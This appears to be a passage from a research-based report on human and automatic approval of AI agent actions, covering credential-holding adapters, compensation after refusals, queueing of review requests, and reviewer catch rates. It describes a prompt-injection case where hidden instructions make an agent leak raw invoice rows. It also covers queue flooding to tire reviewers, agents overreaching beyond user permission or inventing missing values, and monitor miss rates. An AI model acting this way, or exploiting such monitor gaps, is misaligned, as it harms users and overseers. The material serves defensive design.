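None of this works if the agent can merge without the adapter. When developers merged changes by hand, the person who approved a merge usually held the login that permitted it, but now the agent may hold the login while a person approves the change somewhere else. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with the user's credentials within reach. In their design, only the adapter has the credential. A company can enforce this by issuing short-lived tokens that each work for one approved change, blocking the agent's network access to the merge service, or sandboxing the agent. Someone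 who takes over the agent can then prevent merges but can't forge an approval.

If the merge service fails after the approval, the adapter retries with a key derived from the approval record. This would also solve the problem of the two legitimate $400 refunds, because each approval would produce a different key.

The four conditions check that the action matches the approval, but not that the approval is still a good idea. The refund that a colleague has already paid by hand would pass all four. The conditions also use the rules in force when the run began, so a rule that the company tightens during the wait apparently wouldn't apply. Fatmi, by contrast, rejects any approval issued under outdated rules, and none of 50,000 attempts to use such an approval succeeded. A retailer that adopted Guarded Commits should add a step after the approval to recheck the order.

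The evaluation covered only part of the design. Bindschaedler and colleagues generated 999 artificial plans, some with a missing approval step, the wrong type of step, or a step that covered only some branches. Their checker classified all 999 correctly, but they didn't test whether an agent could get around the adapter.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also used 271,035 records of past human decisions about agent-written code, machine translations and writing suggestions. Where the records contained the content, replaying them always reproduced the right fingerprint. The researchers then estimated how many reviews the software could have skipped, either by reusing an earlier decision on an identical case or by applying automatic rules.

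| Type of decision | Skipped through reuse | Skipped through reuse and rules | Skipped reviews where the person had decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-written code | 0.9% | 8.5% | about 1% |
| Machine translation | 16.8% | 25.0% | about 42% |
| Writing suggestions | 72.0% | 72.0% (no rules) | about 38% |

Code changes almost never repeat exactly, so reuse saves very little there. In translation, most of the extra disagreement came from one rule that skipped review of short passages from low-risk subjects. About 63% of its decisions differed from the translators'. Some of these differences were probably harmless, since translators often smooth sentences that are already correct. The records at least made it possible to trace the disagreement to this rule. Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't compare their design with an approval system in use, so nobody knows yet whether it would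 prevent more bad merges.

### Working ahead of the answer

Other customers' tickets don't depend on the refund, so the support agent can safely work on them. Deciding whether to start work that builds on the parked action is harder. Suppose the retailer's coding agent asks to merge a new way of calculating delivery costs. Its next task is to build a checkout page that uses the calculation. The page will take 40 minutes and the approval will take 15. The agent could start the page now, on a private copy of the code.

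Going on pays when

chance of refusal × cost of redoing the dependent work < value of the wait saved

provided that the agent can undo the dependent work. How often reviewers refuse varies a great deal, so take two rates that are far apart. At 3%, the expected rework is 0.03 × 40 = 1.2 minutes, far less than the 15 minutes saved, and the agent should go on. At 39%, it is 15.6 minutes, and the agent should wait. The break-even point is 15 ÷ 40, or 37.5%.

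This calculation assumes the agent reads the answer only after finishing the page. Going on saves 15 minutes if the answer is yes and loses 25 if it is no, because the agent then learns of the refusal at minute 40 instead of minute 15. If the chance of refusal is p, the average saving is 15(1 − p) − 25p = 15 − 40p minutes, which gives the same break-even point.

If the harness can interrupt the agent at minute 15, a refusal delays the agent only by the time needed to undo 15 minutes of work. Even at a refusal rate of 39%, continuing would then save time on average as long as the undoing took less than about 23 minutes, though the company would still have paid for some wasted tokens. For agents that keep working while they wait, delivering refusals promptly may help more than getting faster answers from the reviewer.

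The chance that every pending request will be approved falls as requests accumulate. If an agent has ten requests pending and each has a 97% chance of approval, all ten are approved only 0.97¹⁰ = 74% of the time. With 23 requests, the chance is about even. These figures assume the decisions are independent, but a manager may refuse several requests for the same reason. That makes approval of all ten somewhat more likely than 74%, but it also means that refusals tend to come several at once. The retailer should limit how many unanswered requests any one piece of work can depend on, especially since a growing backlog also lengthens each wait.

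Agents also have to remember which steps depend on which results, and they have not been good at it. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models two or three tasks at once and delayed the results of their tool calls. While a result was pending, weaker models often went straight to the next step of the same task, sometimes inventing the missing values, whereas stronger models switched to another task. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 38% of the task sets. The models tested are now more than a year old.

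Newer models also have trouble handling results that arrive while they work. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 200 tasks in which a main agent hands out jobs to helper agents. All nine did worse when the helpers' results arrived one by one during the work than when they arrived together at the end. The main agents completed 26.0% of the tasks on average with results arriving one by one, compared with 29.7% when they arrived together.

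Zeng and colleagues also scored how well the agents handled each arriving result, from 0 to 100. The average was 40.2 when an outdated result arrived late, 12.2 when a helper failed and 8.6 when a report arrived twice. Recovery programs written for each case scored above 96, so the tasks were solvable. Telling three of the agents to rebuild their plans after every result raised their scores by only about three points.

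Some of the low scores came from agents that ended the run before the result arrived. The same mistake would be serious with approvals, because an agent that declares a ticket finished while a refund awaits approval won't be there to deal with a refusal. The comparison isn't exact, since a manager's "no" is probably easier to recognize than an outdated report from a helper. But the scores are low enough that the harness should keep the list of dependencies instead of relying on the model to track it. Zhang and colleagues' EffectMatch does this by storing each result outside the agent and blocking dependent tasks until it confirms that the result matches the approval.

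### Undoing work after a refusal

Suppose the support agent was too confident that the manager would approve the $400 refund. While it waited, it canceled the customer's replacement parcel, closed the ticket and sent an email saying that the money was on its way, but the manager then refused the refund.

The standard method for cleaning up comes from databases. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long job into small steps and pairs each one with a compensating step that undoes it. *Accompanist* (2026), which describes software for building such systems, gives the example of a shop that reserves a product and then takes payment. If the payment fails, the shop cancels the reservation. A saga guarantees that either every step eventually succeeds or the system rolls back the steps it has completed. The support agent would work backwards, reopening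 the ticket and then reinstating the parcel.

Ordinary sagas rely on a programmer who knows the steps in advance, whereas an agent chooses them as it goes. *SagaLLM* (2025) therefore saves the inputs, outputs and context of each step, along with a graph of which steps depend on which. After a failure, it uses the graph to run the compensating steps in order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for leaving parts of this work to prompts, since a language model can hallucinate. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires every action with side effects to come with an explicit compensating action, which is the better rule for the retailer. If nobody can name the compensating action beforehand, the agent shouldn't act while the approval is pending.

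A compensating step doesn't undo what others did after the original action. The warehouse may have sold the replacement item to someone else. Another agent may have seen the closed ticket and sent the customer a satisfaction survey. The *Five-Plane* architecture leaves open how to handle interleaved actions by several agents, where undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

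Compensating steps may also need approval, so one refusal can add new requests to the queue. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, would treat each step as a separate operation that needs its own authorization. If the agent had paid the refund early, reversing it would mean charging the customer's card, and the retailer would surely want a person to approve that.

If the agent crashes during the clean-up, it may restart and repeat its earlier actions instead of compensating for them. According to *Agent libOS*, a log of past steps isn't enough to prevent this, and the system also needs something like a completion record that it saves together with the change. Few designs do this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory between sessions, found that only 27 of 435 works had any rollback mechanism.

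No compensating step can undo the email to the customer. The agent can send a correction, but the customer has already read that the money is coming and may have spent it. The agent should have done the reversible work first and held the email until the manager answered. Reordering doesn't help when the action waiting for approval is itself irreversible, and it should never run before it is approved.

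## How approval queues behave under load

When an agent needs a manager's approval for an irreversible refund, the wait depends mostly on how many other requests the manager already has. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts the wait from a few numbers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of running many agents together.

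### One reviewer and one queue

Suppose the agents send the manager λ requests an hour (the arrival rate), and the manager can decide μ requests an hour when working without a break (the service rate). The utilization, ρ = λ/μ, is the share of time the manager is busy. According to *Queueing models and some fundamental relations*, a chapter of lecture notes, ρ has to stay below 1 or the queue grows without limit. The queue also grows without limit when ρ is exactly 1, unless requests arrive at regular intervals and reviews all take the same time, because the manager has no spare capacity to make up for idle time.

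Little's law holds for any queue that doesn't keep growing, whatever the order of service:

L = λW

By Little's law, the average number of open requests (L) equals the average arrival rate (λ) times the average time from request to answer (W). In an example from Tian Pan's *Human-in-the-Loop Is a Queue, and Queues Have Dynamics*, agents send 1,200 requests a day around the clock and an answer takes four hours, so 200 requests are open at any moment.

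For a single reviewer, one more step gives the wait itself. A new request finds L others ahead of it on average, each needing 1/μ hours, and then needs 1/μ hours of its own. So W = (L + 1)/μ. Replacing L with λW gives

W = 1/(μ − λ)

The wait therefore depends on the gap between the two rates. The waits below are for a manager who takes two minutes per decision, or 30 decisions an hour.

| Requests per hour | Manager busy | Mean time to an answer | Open requests |
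|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes | 4 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes | 29 |

Going from 15 requests to 24 adds six minutes to the wait, while going from 27 to 29 adds forty. If a team adds agents gradually, waits may barely change for months and then suddenly rise sharply, even though the manager and the software are the same.

These are averages, and many requests take much longer. *The M/M/1 system*, another chapter of the lecture notes, shows that the chance of a request taking more than *a* times the mean is e^(−*a*). At 27 requests an hour, about one request in twenty takes more than an hour.

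The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, so most are short and a few are long. It also assumes that the manager answers requests in order of arrival and does nothing else all day, which is the least realistic assumption. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the person a probability a of being available in each period, so an answer takes 1/a periods on average even if no other requests are waiting. A manager who can spend half the day on approvals can decide an average of 15 requests an hour over the whole day, so the queue would keep growing if 24 arrived each hour.

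### Uneven reviews, bursts and shared queues

The variety of the requests matters as well as their number. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula that allows any mix of review times:

wait before review = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean review time

Here c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. It is 0 if every review takes exactly two minutes and 1 if review times are exponentially distributed. At 27 requests an hour, the wait is 9 minutes in the first case and 18 in the second.

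Suppose instead that 81% of the requests take ten seconds and 19% take ten minutes, the two review times that Fortin guessed. The mean is still about two minutes, but c² is about 3.7 and the wait rises to 42 minutes. This delay is most disproportionate for the quick requests, which wait 42 minutes for a ten-second review. Preparing the slow requests better would shorten the wait for the requests behind them.

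Bursts of requests and pauses in reviewing have a similar effect. If 20 agents start work at 9:00 and all reach a gate at 9:30, the last answer comes at 10:10, even if the manager was free at 9:30. If requests arrive at 24 an hour and the manager spends an hour in a meeting, 24 pile up. The backlog then shrinks by only 6 an hour, so it takes four hours to clear. At 27 requests an hour it takes nine hours, which is longer than the working day.

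Requests wait much less time when two managers share one queue than when each has their own. With 27 requests an hour going to each manager, the wait before review is 18 minutes. If all 54 go into one line and the next free manager takes the first request, the wait falls to about 8.5 minutes, because neither manager sits idle while the other has a backlog. *Machine-repairmen problem*, also from the lecture notes, describes a factory with 60 machines and 10 repairers that makes 35.3 parts a day if each repairer looks after six machines, and 39.7 if all ten look after all sixty.

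The gain depends on reviewers being interchangeable. A warehouse supervisor who has never seen the customer database can help review refunds but not deletions from it. For the same reason, Bartolucci and Vivo count only the scarce senior reviewers or specialists as capacity.

### Blocked agents stop asking and deferred agents don't

So far the arrival rate has been fixed, but the kind of approval affects it. Suppose the retailer grows to 40 agents, each working 20 minutes between requests, and the manager still takes two minutes per review.

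Under blocking approval, an agent with an open request can't make another, so the queue never exceeds 40 requests. Textbooks call this the finite-source or machine-repair model. The second name comes from the example of a repairer who looks after a fixed set of machines, where a broken machine can't break down again until it is fixed. LINDO's *Machine Repairman Model* explains that new requests arrive more slowly when many members of the group are already waiting.

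The manager in this example is nearly always busy and decides 30 requests an hour. The 40 agents share those decisions, so each gets one every 40/30 hours, or 80 minutes. Each agent works for 20 of those minutes and waits for about 60, so at any moment roughly 10 agents are working and 30 are waiting. This is a poor use of the agents, but the queue doesn't grow as the day goes on.

Under deferred approval, all 40 keep working and each makes three requests an hour. The manager receives 120 an hour and decides 30. *AI Space Physics* (2026), a proposal for governing institutions of AI agents, writes the bookkeeping as

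next backlog = max(0, backlog + arrivals − review capacity)

which here means 90 more open requests every hour. After eight hours there are 720, or 24 hours of reviewing.

The difference is largest overnight. If the manager leaves at 6 p.m., each blocked agent makes at most one request and stops. At 9 a.m. the manager finds 40 requests, which take 80 minutes to review. If approvals are deferred and the agents never run out of work, the manager finds 1,800 requests, which take 60 hours to review.

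A reviewer saturates at about

1 + μ/λ = 1 + 30/3 = 11 agents

where λ is now the rate at which one working agent makes requests. Each agent's cycle is 20 minutes of work and two of review, and 11 two-minute reviews fill those 22 minutes exactly. With random timing, the two arrangements behave like this:

| Agents | Blocking: mean time to an answer | Deferral: mean time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
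| 5 | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 9 | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 11 | 6 minutes | No limit: backlog grows by 3 an hour |
| 20 | 20 minutes | No limit: backlog grows by 30 an hour |
| 40 | 60 minutes | No limit: backlog grows by 90 an hour |

With 40 agents, the manager approves or refuses 30 actions an hour whether approvals are blocking or deferred. Deferral helps when the agents have plenty of useful work that needs no approval. If their work leads mainly to more gated actions, deferral replaces idle agents with a backlog of requests, some of which will be stale by the time the manager reaches them.

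Deferral may also make agents ask more often. Wang, Liu and Wang modeled agents that lack a piece of information and can either search old records or ask a person. An agent with nothing else to do should often search first, because waiting for a person wastes its time, while an agent with other work should often ask at once, because the answer can arrive while it works and searching would interrupt that work. In one example, adding a single unit of other work raised the chance of needing a person's answer from 50% to 75%. An agent choosing between asking for permission and looking for a harmless alternative faces much the same trade-off, though the model covers questions rather than approvals.

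### Which request should come first?

Most queues start out first come, first served. Tian Pan objects that this can leave a large payment waiting behind three hundred trivial requests.

The classic alternative is the cμ rule, under which reviewers first take the request with the highest c × μ, where c is the cost of each minute the request waits and μ is the number of such requests a reviewer can decide per minute. Suppose a refund costs the retailer $0.50 for each minute of delay and takes one minute to review, while a deletion costs $2 a minute and takes ten. The refund scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the deletion 2 × 1/10 = 0.2. If the refund goes first, the delays cost $0.50 + $22 = $22.50. If the deletion goes first, they cost $20 + $5.50 = $25.50. Reviewing the refund first is cheaper, even though the deletion is more urgent, because it delays the deletion by only a minute.

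Giving one group priority mostly shifts waiting time to another. In an example from *Priority Queues* (2014), a set of teaching slides, two groups of customers each wait 14 seconds. Giving one group priority cuts its wait to 7 seconds and raises the other's to 23. The average over all customers stays at 14 because the two groups take equally long to serve. Teams that mark their own requests as urgent therefore delay everyone else's, and the label stops working once most requests carry it.

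The cμ rule's main failure is starvation. If quick refunds keep arriving, the manager may never get to the deletion. *Fluid Limits for Shortest Job First with Aging* (2020) studies the usual remedy, raising a job's priority as it waits. *LookAhead* (2026) describes a simple version in which priority grows at a steady rate that is higher for some classes of job, so an old deletion eventually overtakes a new refund.

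Each extra hour of waiting may cost more than the last, as when a customer gets angrier by the hour. *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs* (Van Mieghem, 1995) extends the rule to this case by using the current hourly cost of waiting, and proves that the extended rule is close to optimal when the queue is heavily loaded. At ordinary loads, it can perform badly when requests have deadlines. Suppose the retailer has promised a refund by 5 p.m. and a delay costs nothing until then. The refund has a priority of zero until 5 p.m. and moves to the front of the queue only once the promise is broken.

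*Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule* (Li, Gurushankar and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by scoring a request on what waiting will cost after a further random delay. The delay averages 1/(μ − λ) for that type of request, which is the mean time from the first table. With a capacity of 30 refunds an hour, that is about 20 minutes when 27 arrive each hour and about an hour when 29 do. The busier the queue, the earlier a request with a deadline moves up. In the paper's simulations, this rule beat all the existing rules tested.

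The basic cμ rule also ignores the effort of switching. *Dynamic Repair and Maintenance of Heterogeneous Machines Dispersed on a Network* (2026) gives an example in which a repairer has to travel between two machines, and in one situation the best plan is to leave the machine with the higher score while it still needs repair. The example has a fixed set of machines, like a set of blocked agents, so a company with blocking approvals can't assume the rule is exactly right.

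Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no score calculated from each request alone always gives the best order when agents might still find the answers themselves. In their example, request A is urgent but its agent will probably find the answer in the records, while request B is less urgent and its agent probably won't. If only those two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third request arrives that only the person can resolve, B should go first, because A's agent may well find its answer in the meantime, leaving the person free to handle the third.

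Their method estimates how much each pair of requests delays the other. In simulations, it outperformed three common rules for deciding when to ask by 18–31%. Approvals are usually simpler, because an agent can't get permission by searching for it. Wang, Liu and Wang show that answering in order of urgency is optimal when every request needs the person, all requests take equally long, and the agents have no other work left. A retailer can start with the cμ rule, raise the priority of requests as they wait, and consider more complicated methods later.

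### Batches, expiry and limits

A manager who reviews similar requests together spends less time switching between tasks. Suppose a refund review takes one minute to open the order system and find the policy, and another minute to judge the refund. Ten refunds in a row take 11 minutes instead of 20 because the manager does the first step only once, which raises capacity from 30 refunds an hour to about 54.

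Batching adds delay because a batch takes time to fill. At 24 refunds an hour, the first of ten waits about 22 minutes for the last to arrive. The retailer can limit this by releasing a batch when it reaches ten items or its oldest item is ten minutes old, whichever comes first. An "approve all" button would make it easy to miss one wrong refund among nine right ones, so the screen should let the manager refuse items one by one and keep anything unusual out of the batch.

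#### Expiry

An expiry time removes requests that have waited too long. Tian Pan suggests setting one for each request, perhaps ten minutes for an interactive task and an hour for background work. Expiry protects against stale approvals and stops the backlog from growing forever, but it has an odd side effect in an overloaded queue.

The 40 deferred agents send about 120 requests an hour, and the manager decides 30. If requests expire after an hour, the other 90 expire. If the manager takes the oldest first, the next request is always about to expire, so nearly every decision comes almost an hour late. Taking the newest first would cut the typical wait before review to about 30 seconds for requests that get an answer, but 90 would still expire each hour. It would also reward any agent that withdraws and resends its request. Sorting by how much harm a delay would do is safer, because at least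 the requests that expire are the least important.

#### What to do when time runs out

*Human in the Loop*, a guide to designing agent systems, offers three responses to a timeout: approve the action, deny it or pass it to a second reviewer. It suggests approval as the default for low-risk actions. In the overloaded queue, that default would let 90 actions an hour run without review. If the retailer accepts that, it should take those actions out of the queue so the manager spends no time on them. Approving on timeout also gives an attacker a reason to flood the queue, since a long enough queue would make any action time out.

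Denying expired requests is the safer default, but agents may respond by asking again. Call centers have the same problem when callers hang up and redial. If all 90 agents whose requests expired try again, the manager gets 210 requests the next hour instead of 120, and the queue starts growing again despite the expiry rule. The harness should let an agent resubmit only after a delay and only if it still needs the action.

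Escalation to a second person works well for the occasional request missed while the manager is at lunch, but not as a cure for overload. At 27 requests an hour, 47% take longer than 15 minutes, so a 15-minute escalation rule would send the second reviewer a steady stream of work. If that person is more senior, the retailer would be sending routine refunds to its most expensive reviewer. It would do better to have both people share one queue from the start. Whenever two people can answer the same request, the software has to accept only the first answer.

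#### Limits on open requests

Limiting each agent's open requests makes deferral behave more like blocking. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) deals with robots that queue for one human operator. The queue can grow indefinitely if every robot joins and stays until the operator gets to it, so the robots learn when to join.

Little's law helps to choose the limit on open requests. If the retailer wants answers within an hour on average and the manager decides 30 requests an hour, about 30 can be open at once, which is less than one for each of the 40 agents. Even a limit of three per agent would allow 120 open requests, or a four-hour wait. A shared limit of 30 would meet the target, provided it reserves some places for urgent requests so that trivial ones can't fill the queue.

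A limit on the queue moves the waiting elsewhere more than it reduces it, because agents that reach the limit have to stop or find work that needs no approval. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a design for reviewing AI output in high-stakes fields, similarly notes that capping the reviewer's workload keeps each review substantive but doesn't by itself limit the backlog. If demand keeps growing and capacity doesn't, the system must admit a shrinking share of requests. If requests grow 5% a month, a team with just enough capacity to review all of them today will be able to review only 56% of them a year from now.

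Limits also protect the queue from deliberate flooding. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated an attacker who hides one harmful action among harmless ones, with a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 requests. When the gate sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the harmful one a 40% chance of approval. When the gate sent only 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. Turan assumed the rate at which the reviewer tires, so the percentages are weak evidence about real people, but the simulation shows how a cautious gate can help an attacker tire the reviewer.

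### More reviewers, fewer requests or faster clicks

The 40 deferred agents need more than four reviewers, since they send requests exactly as fast as four can answer them. With five reviewers on a shared queue, the mean time to an answer is about three minutes. The retailer could instead remove four fifths of the requests. One manager would then get 24 an hour, and the mean time to an answer would be ten minutes.

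Even a small cut in requests helps when a queue is close to its limit. Taking 5 of 29 requests an hour away from one manager reduces the mean time per request from 60 minutes to 10. Tian Pan thinks companies add staff too quickly and should usually let clearly safe requests skip the queue. *Human in the Loop* recommends flagging only the riskiest 1–5% of actions. Neither offers data for these figures, and the right share to flag depends on what the agents do. Some actions are too dangerous to run without review, however long the queue is.

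Faster decisions can shorten waits more than a second reviewer would, without the expense of hiring one. If the manager with 29 requests an hour starts taking one minute per review instead of two, the mean time to an answer drops from 60 minutes to about 2. Adding a second reviewer, with reviews still taking two minutes, would reduce it to 2.6 minutes. But waiting times would improve just as much if the manager sped up by no longer reading the requests.

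Some of that speed can be real if the requests arrive better prepared. But if the manager is just reading less, some of the missed errors create more work later. Suppose one hurried approval in ten leads to a problem that takes the manager 15 minutes to fix. Each request then takes an average of 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.5 minutes of the manager's time, more than the two minutes needed for a careful review. Capacity falls to 24 requests an hour, and with 29 arriving, the backlog grows by 5 an hour.

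Bartolucci and Vivo analyze this effect in work that people do by hand or with AI drafts. In their illustration, a manual task takes an hour. Reviewing an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts contain an error that escapes review and takes another 2 hours 20 minutes to fix on average. The AI route therefore averages 51 minutes per task, compared with 60 for the manual route. But at an arrival rate of one task every two hours, their formula gives a wait of 42 minutes before work starts on the AI route and 33 on the manual route, because the occasional long repair delays every task behind it. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the saving in average time outweighs these delays, and the AI route has the shorter queue. They chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism rather than measuring them at a company.

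Their model also predicts that reviewers will check less when the queue is long, even if they aren't tired or careless. Each minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so a reviewer who takes those delays into account lets more risky drafts through. In one example, as riskier drafts became more common and the queue got longer, the reviewer's best policy went from skipping drafts with less than an 11% chance of error to skipping those with less than 33%. A company that judges its reviewers by queue length also pushes them to check less.

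*Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) models an operator who can review a task normally, review it with extra care, rest, or skip it. Skipping keeps the queue stable. Reviewers with an overloaded approval queue will also skip some requests, so the retailer should decide in advance which ones and have the software refuse them. Otherwise, a rushed manager would probably click "approve" without reviewing them.

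### What to measure

Average waiting time can mislead badly because it usually covers only the requests that have been answered. In the example of the 40 deferred agents, a manager who starts at 9:00 with an empty queue will have answered 30 requests by 10:00, after an average wait of about 22 minutes. That average looks acceptable, but 90 requests are still open, the oldest has waited 45 minutes, and a request that arrives at 10:00 will wait three hours.

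The retailer should therefore track several things together:

- The arrival rate and the number of decisions per hour. If arrivals stay ahead for more than a short burst, the other measures will soon get worse.
- The median wait and the wait that 95% of requests stay under. *Human in the Loop* recommends both. At 27 requests an hour, they would be about 14 minutes and 60 minutes.
- The age of the requests that are still open, especially the oldest. This is the quickest way to spot starvation, which an average can hide for weeks.
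- The share of requests that expire or go to a second reviewer. Without it, a queue that drops its slowest requests appears to be getting faster.
- The time per decision, next to the approval rate.

Each of these measures needs a breakdown by type of action, since 500 quick refunds can hide three deletions that nobody has looked at. Resubmissions should be counted separately in the arrival rate, or a burst of retries will look like new demand.

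Time per decision is the hardest to interpret. Tian Pan's warning sign is a sharp drop in review time while the approval rate stays the same or rises, which suggests that reviewers have stopped judging each item. But better-prepared requests would produce the same pattern. The retailer can tell the two apart by having a second person slowly recheck a sample of the approved actions without knowing what the first reviewer decided.

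## What human reviewers and automatic checks catch

A short queue does little good if the manager approves the wrong refunds. The catch rate is the share of harmful proposed actions that a reviewer or check refuses. The retailer also needs to know how many harmless actions the reviewer refuses, because a manager who refused everything would have a perfect catch rate but would also block every legitimate refund.

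### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

The largest test of human reviewers comes from Anthropic, which published it in August 2026 to explain why it was making auto mode the default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

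Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It allowed only 6 of the commands that testers refused and blocked 800 that they approved.

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone. The testers added little because they refused only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

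Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This is probably approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

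People protecting their own code or customers would probably catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. The testers had neither to lose, and someone paid to finish a task in a test environment may approve a command that would alarm them at work. Anthropic was also measuring its own product, and it didn't publish how many harmless commands the testers and the check each refused in this test. But even if reviewers with something at stake caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would catch 41%, less than half the check's rate.

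### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic suggests that many users click by reflex, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish this. If 3% of prompts deserve a refusal, a perfect reviewer approves 97%. Someone who misses nearly every dangerous command could have the same approval rate by refusing 3% of prompts for unrelated reasons, such as wanting the work done differently. The rate depends mostly on what agents propose, and most of what coding agents propose is safe.

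Users refuse 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look at plans more closely. That seems likely, since a plan arrives at a natural pause and describes work the user cares about. But users often refuse a plan just because they want the work done another way, so the 39% figure doesn't show how often they notice a dangerous step.

Developers' own reports are better evidence that people skim. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. A command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code the developer reviews.

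Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because the heaviest users see more incidents and also have more prompts to answer. Wu and colleagues relied on self-reports from developers recruited through social media and a paid panel, so the 61% may not hold for developers in general.

### What the reviewer sees

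Even an attentive reviewer can't catch a problem that the approval prompt doesn't show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent may use email, and the file name looks ordinary. The request is harmful only because the agent put the raw rows in the file several steps earlier.

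Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers one of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on harmful requests.

| What the screen shows | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact parameters as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
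| The same facts, with the consequence put together in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

For the invoice example, the last screen shows that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and links to the supporting steps. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. It is less certain that organizing the same facts better helped. After adjustment, the difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. In cases that depended on a chain through several intermediate files, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests on each of the last two screens.

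Even with the plainest screen, the volunteers caught 45% of harmful requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. But they knew that reviewing was their job, and they had only 12 requests to judge, half of them harmful on average. A manager who sees one bad refund in 500 has much less reason to stay alert. The ranking of the screens is therefore more useful to the retailer than the catch rates.

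With the better screen, a decision takes about twice as long as with the short description, so the manager can answer about half as many requests in an hour. That may be too slow for routine refunds, but an extra 17 seconds matters little when the request is to delete 3,000 customer records.

### How Claude Code's automatic check decides

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, so the check makes a large share of the approval decisions that developers used to make. Suppose a developer at the retailer asks the coding agent to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated side copies of the software. The agent lists the copies on the shared server and proposes to delete all those that match a pattern.

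The listing is harmless and skips the check. The deletion goes to the checking model, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the checking model toward a bad decision. Anthropic found that including them, along with tool results, made the check worse at detecting overreach. A version given only the tool calls missed the least overreach, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

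The first step is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model rereads the same text and reasons before deciding. It considers what a command would actually do, so hiding a deletion inside a script shouldn't get it past the check. It then compares the action with more than twenty blocking rules, a short list of exceptions, and what the user has authorized.

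Anthropic's results from March 2026 show what the second step gains and loses:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both steps | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An agent overreaches when it tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. If 10 of every 10,000 tool calls are overreaching, the second step prevents about 810 wrong refusals but lets through roughly one more overreaching action. That is a good trade for ordinary coding, but a poor one if the missed action is likely to be a large payment to the wrong account.

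The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. That kind of overreach may also be harder for a model to detect.

#### What happens after a refusal

When the check refuses an action, it gives the agent the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. The agent might then list the old branches and ask the developer which ones to delete, or delete only the copies on the developer's own machine. So a wrong refusal usually means one more attempt. If wrong refusals ended the session, even a 0.4% rate would be a serious nuisance in long tasks.

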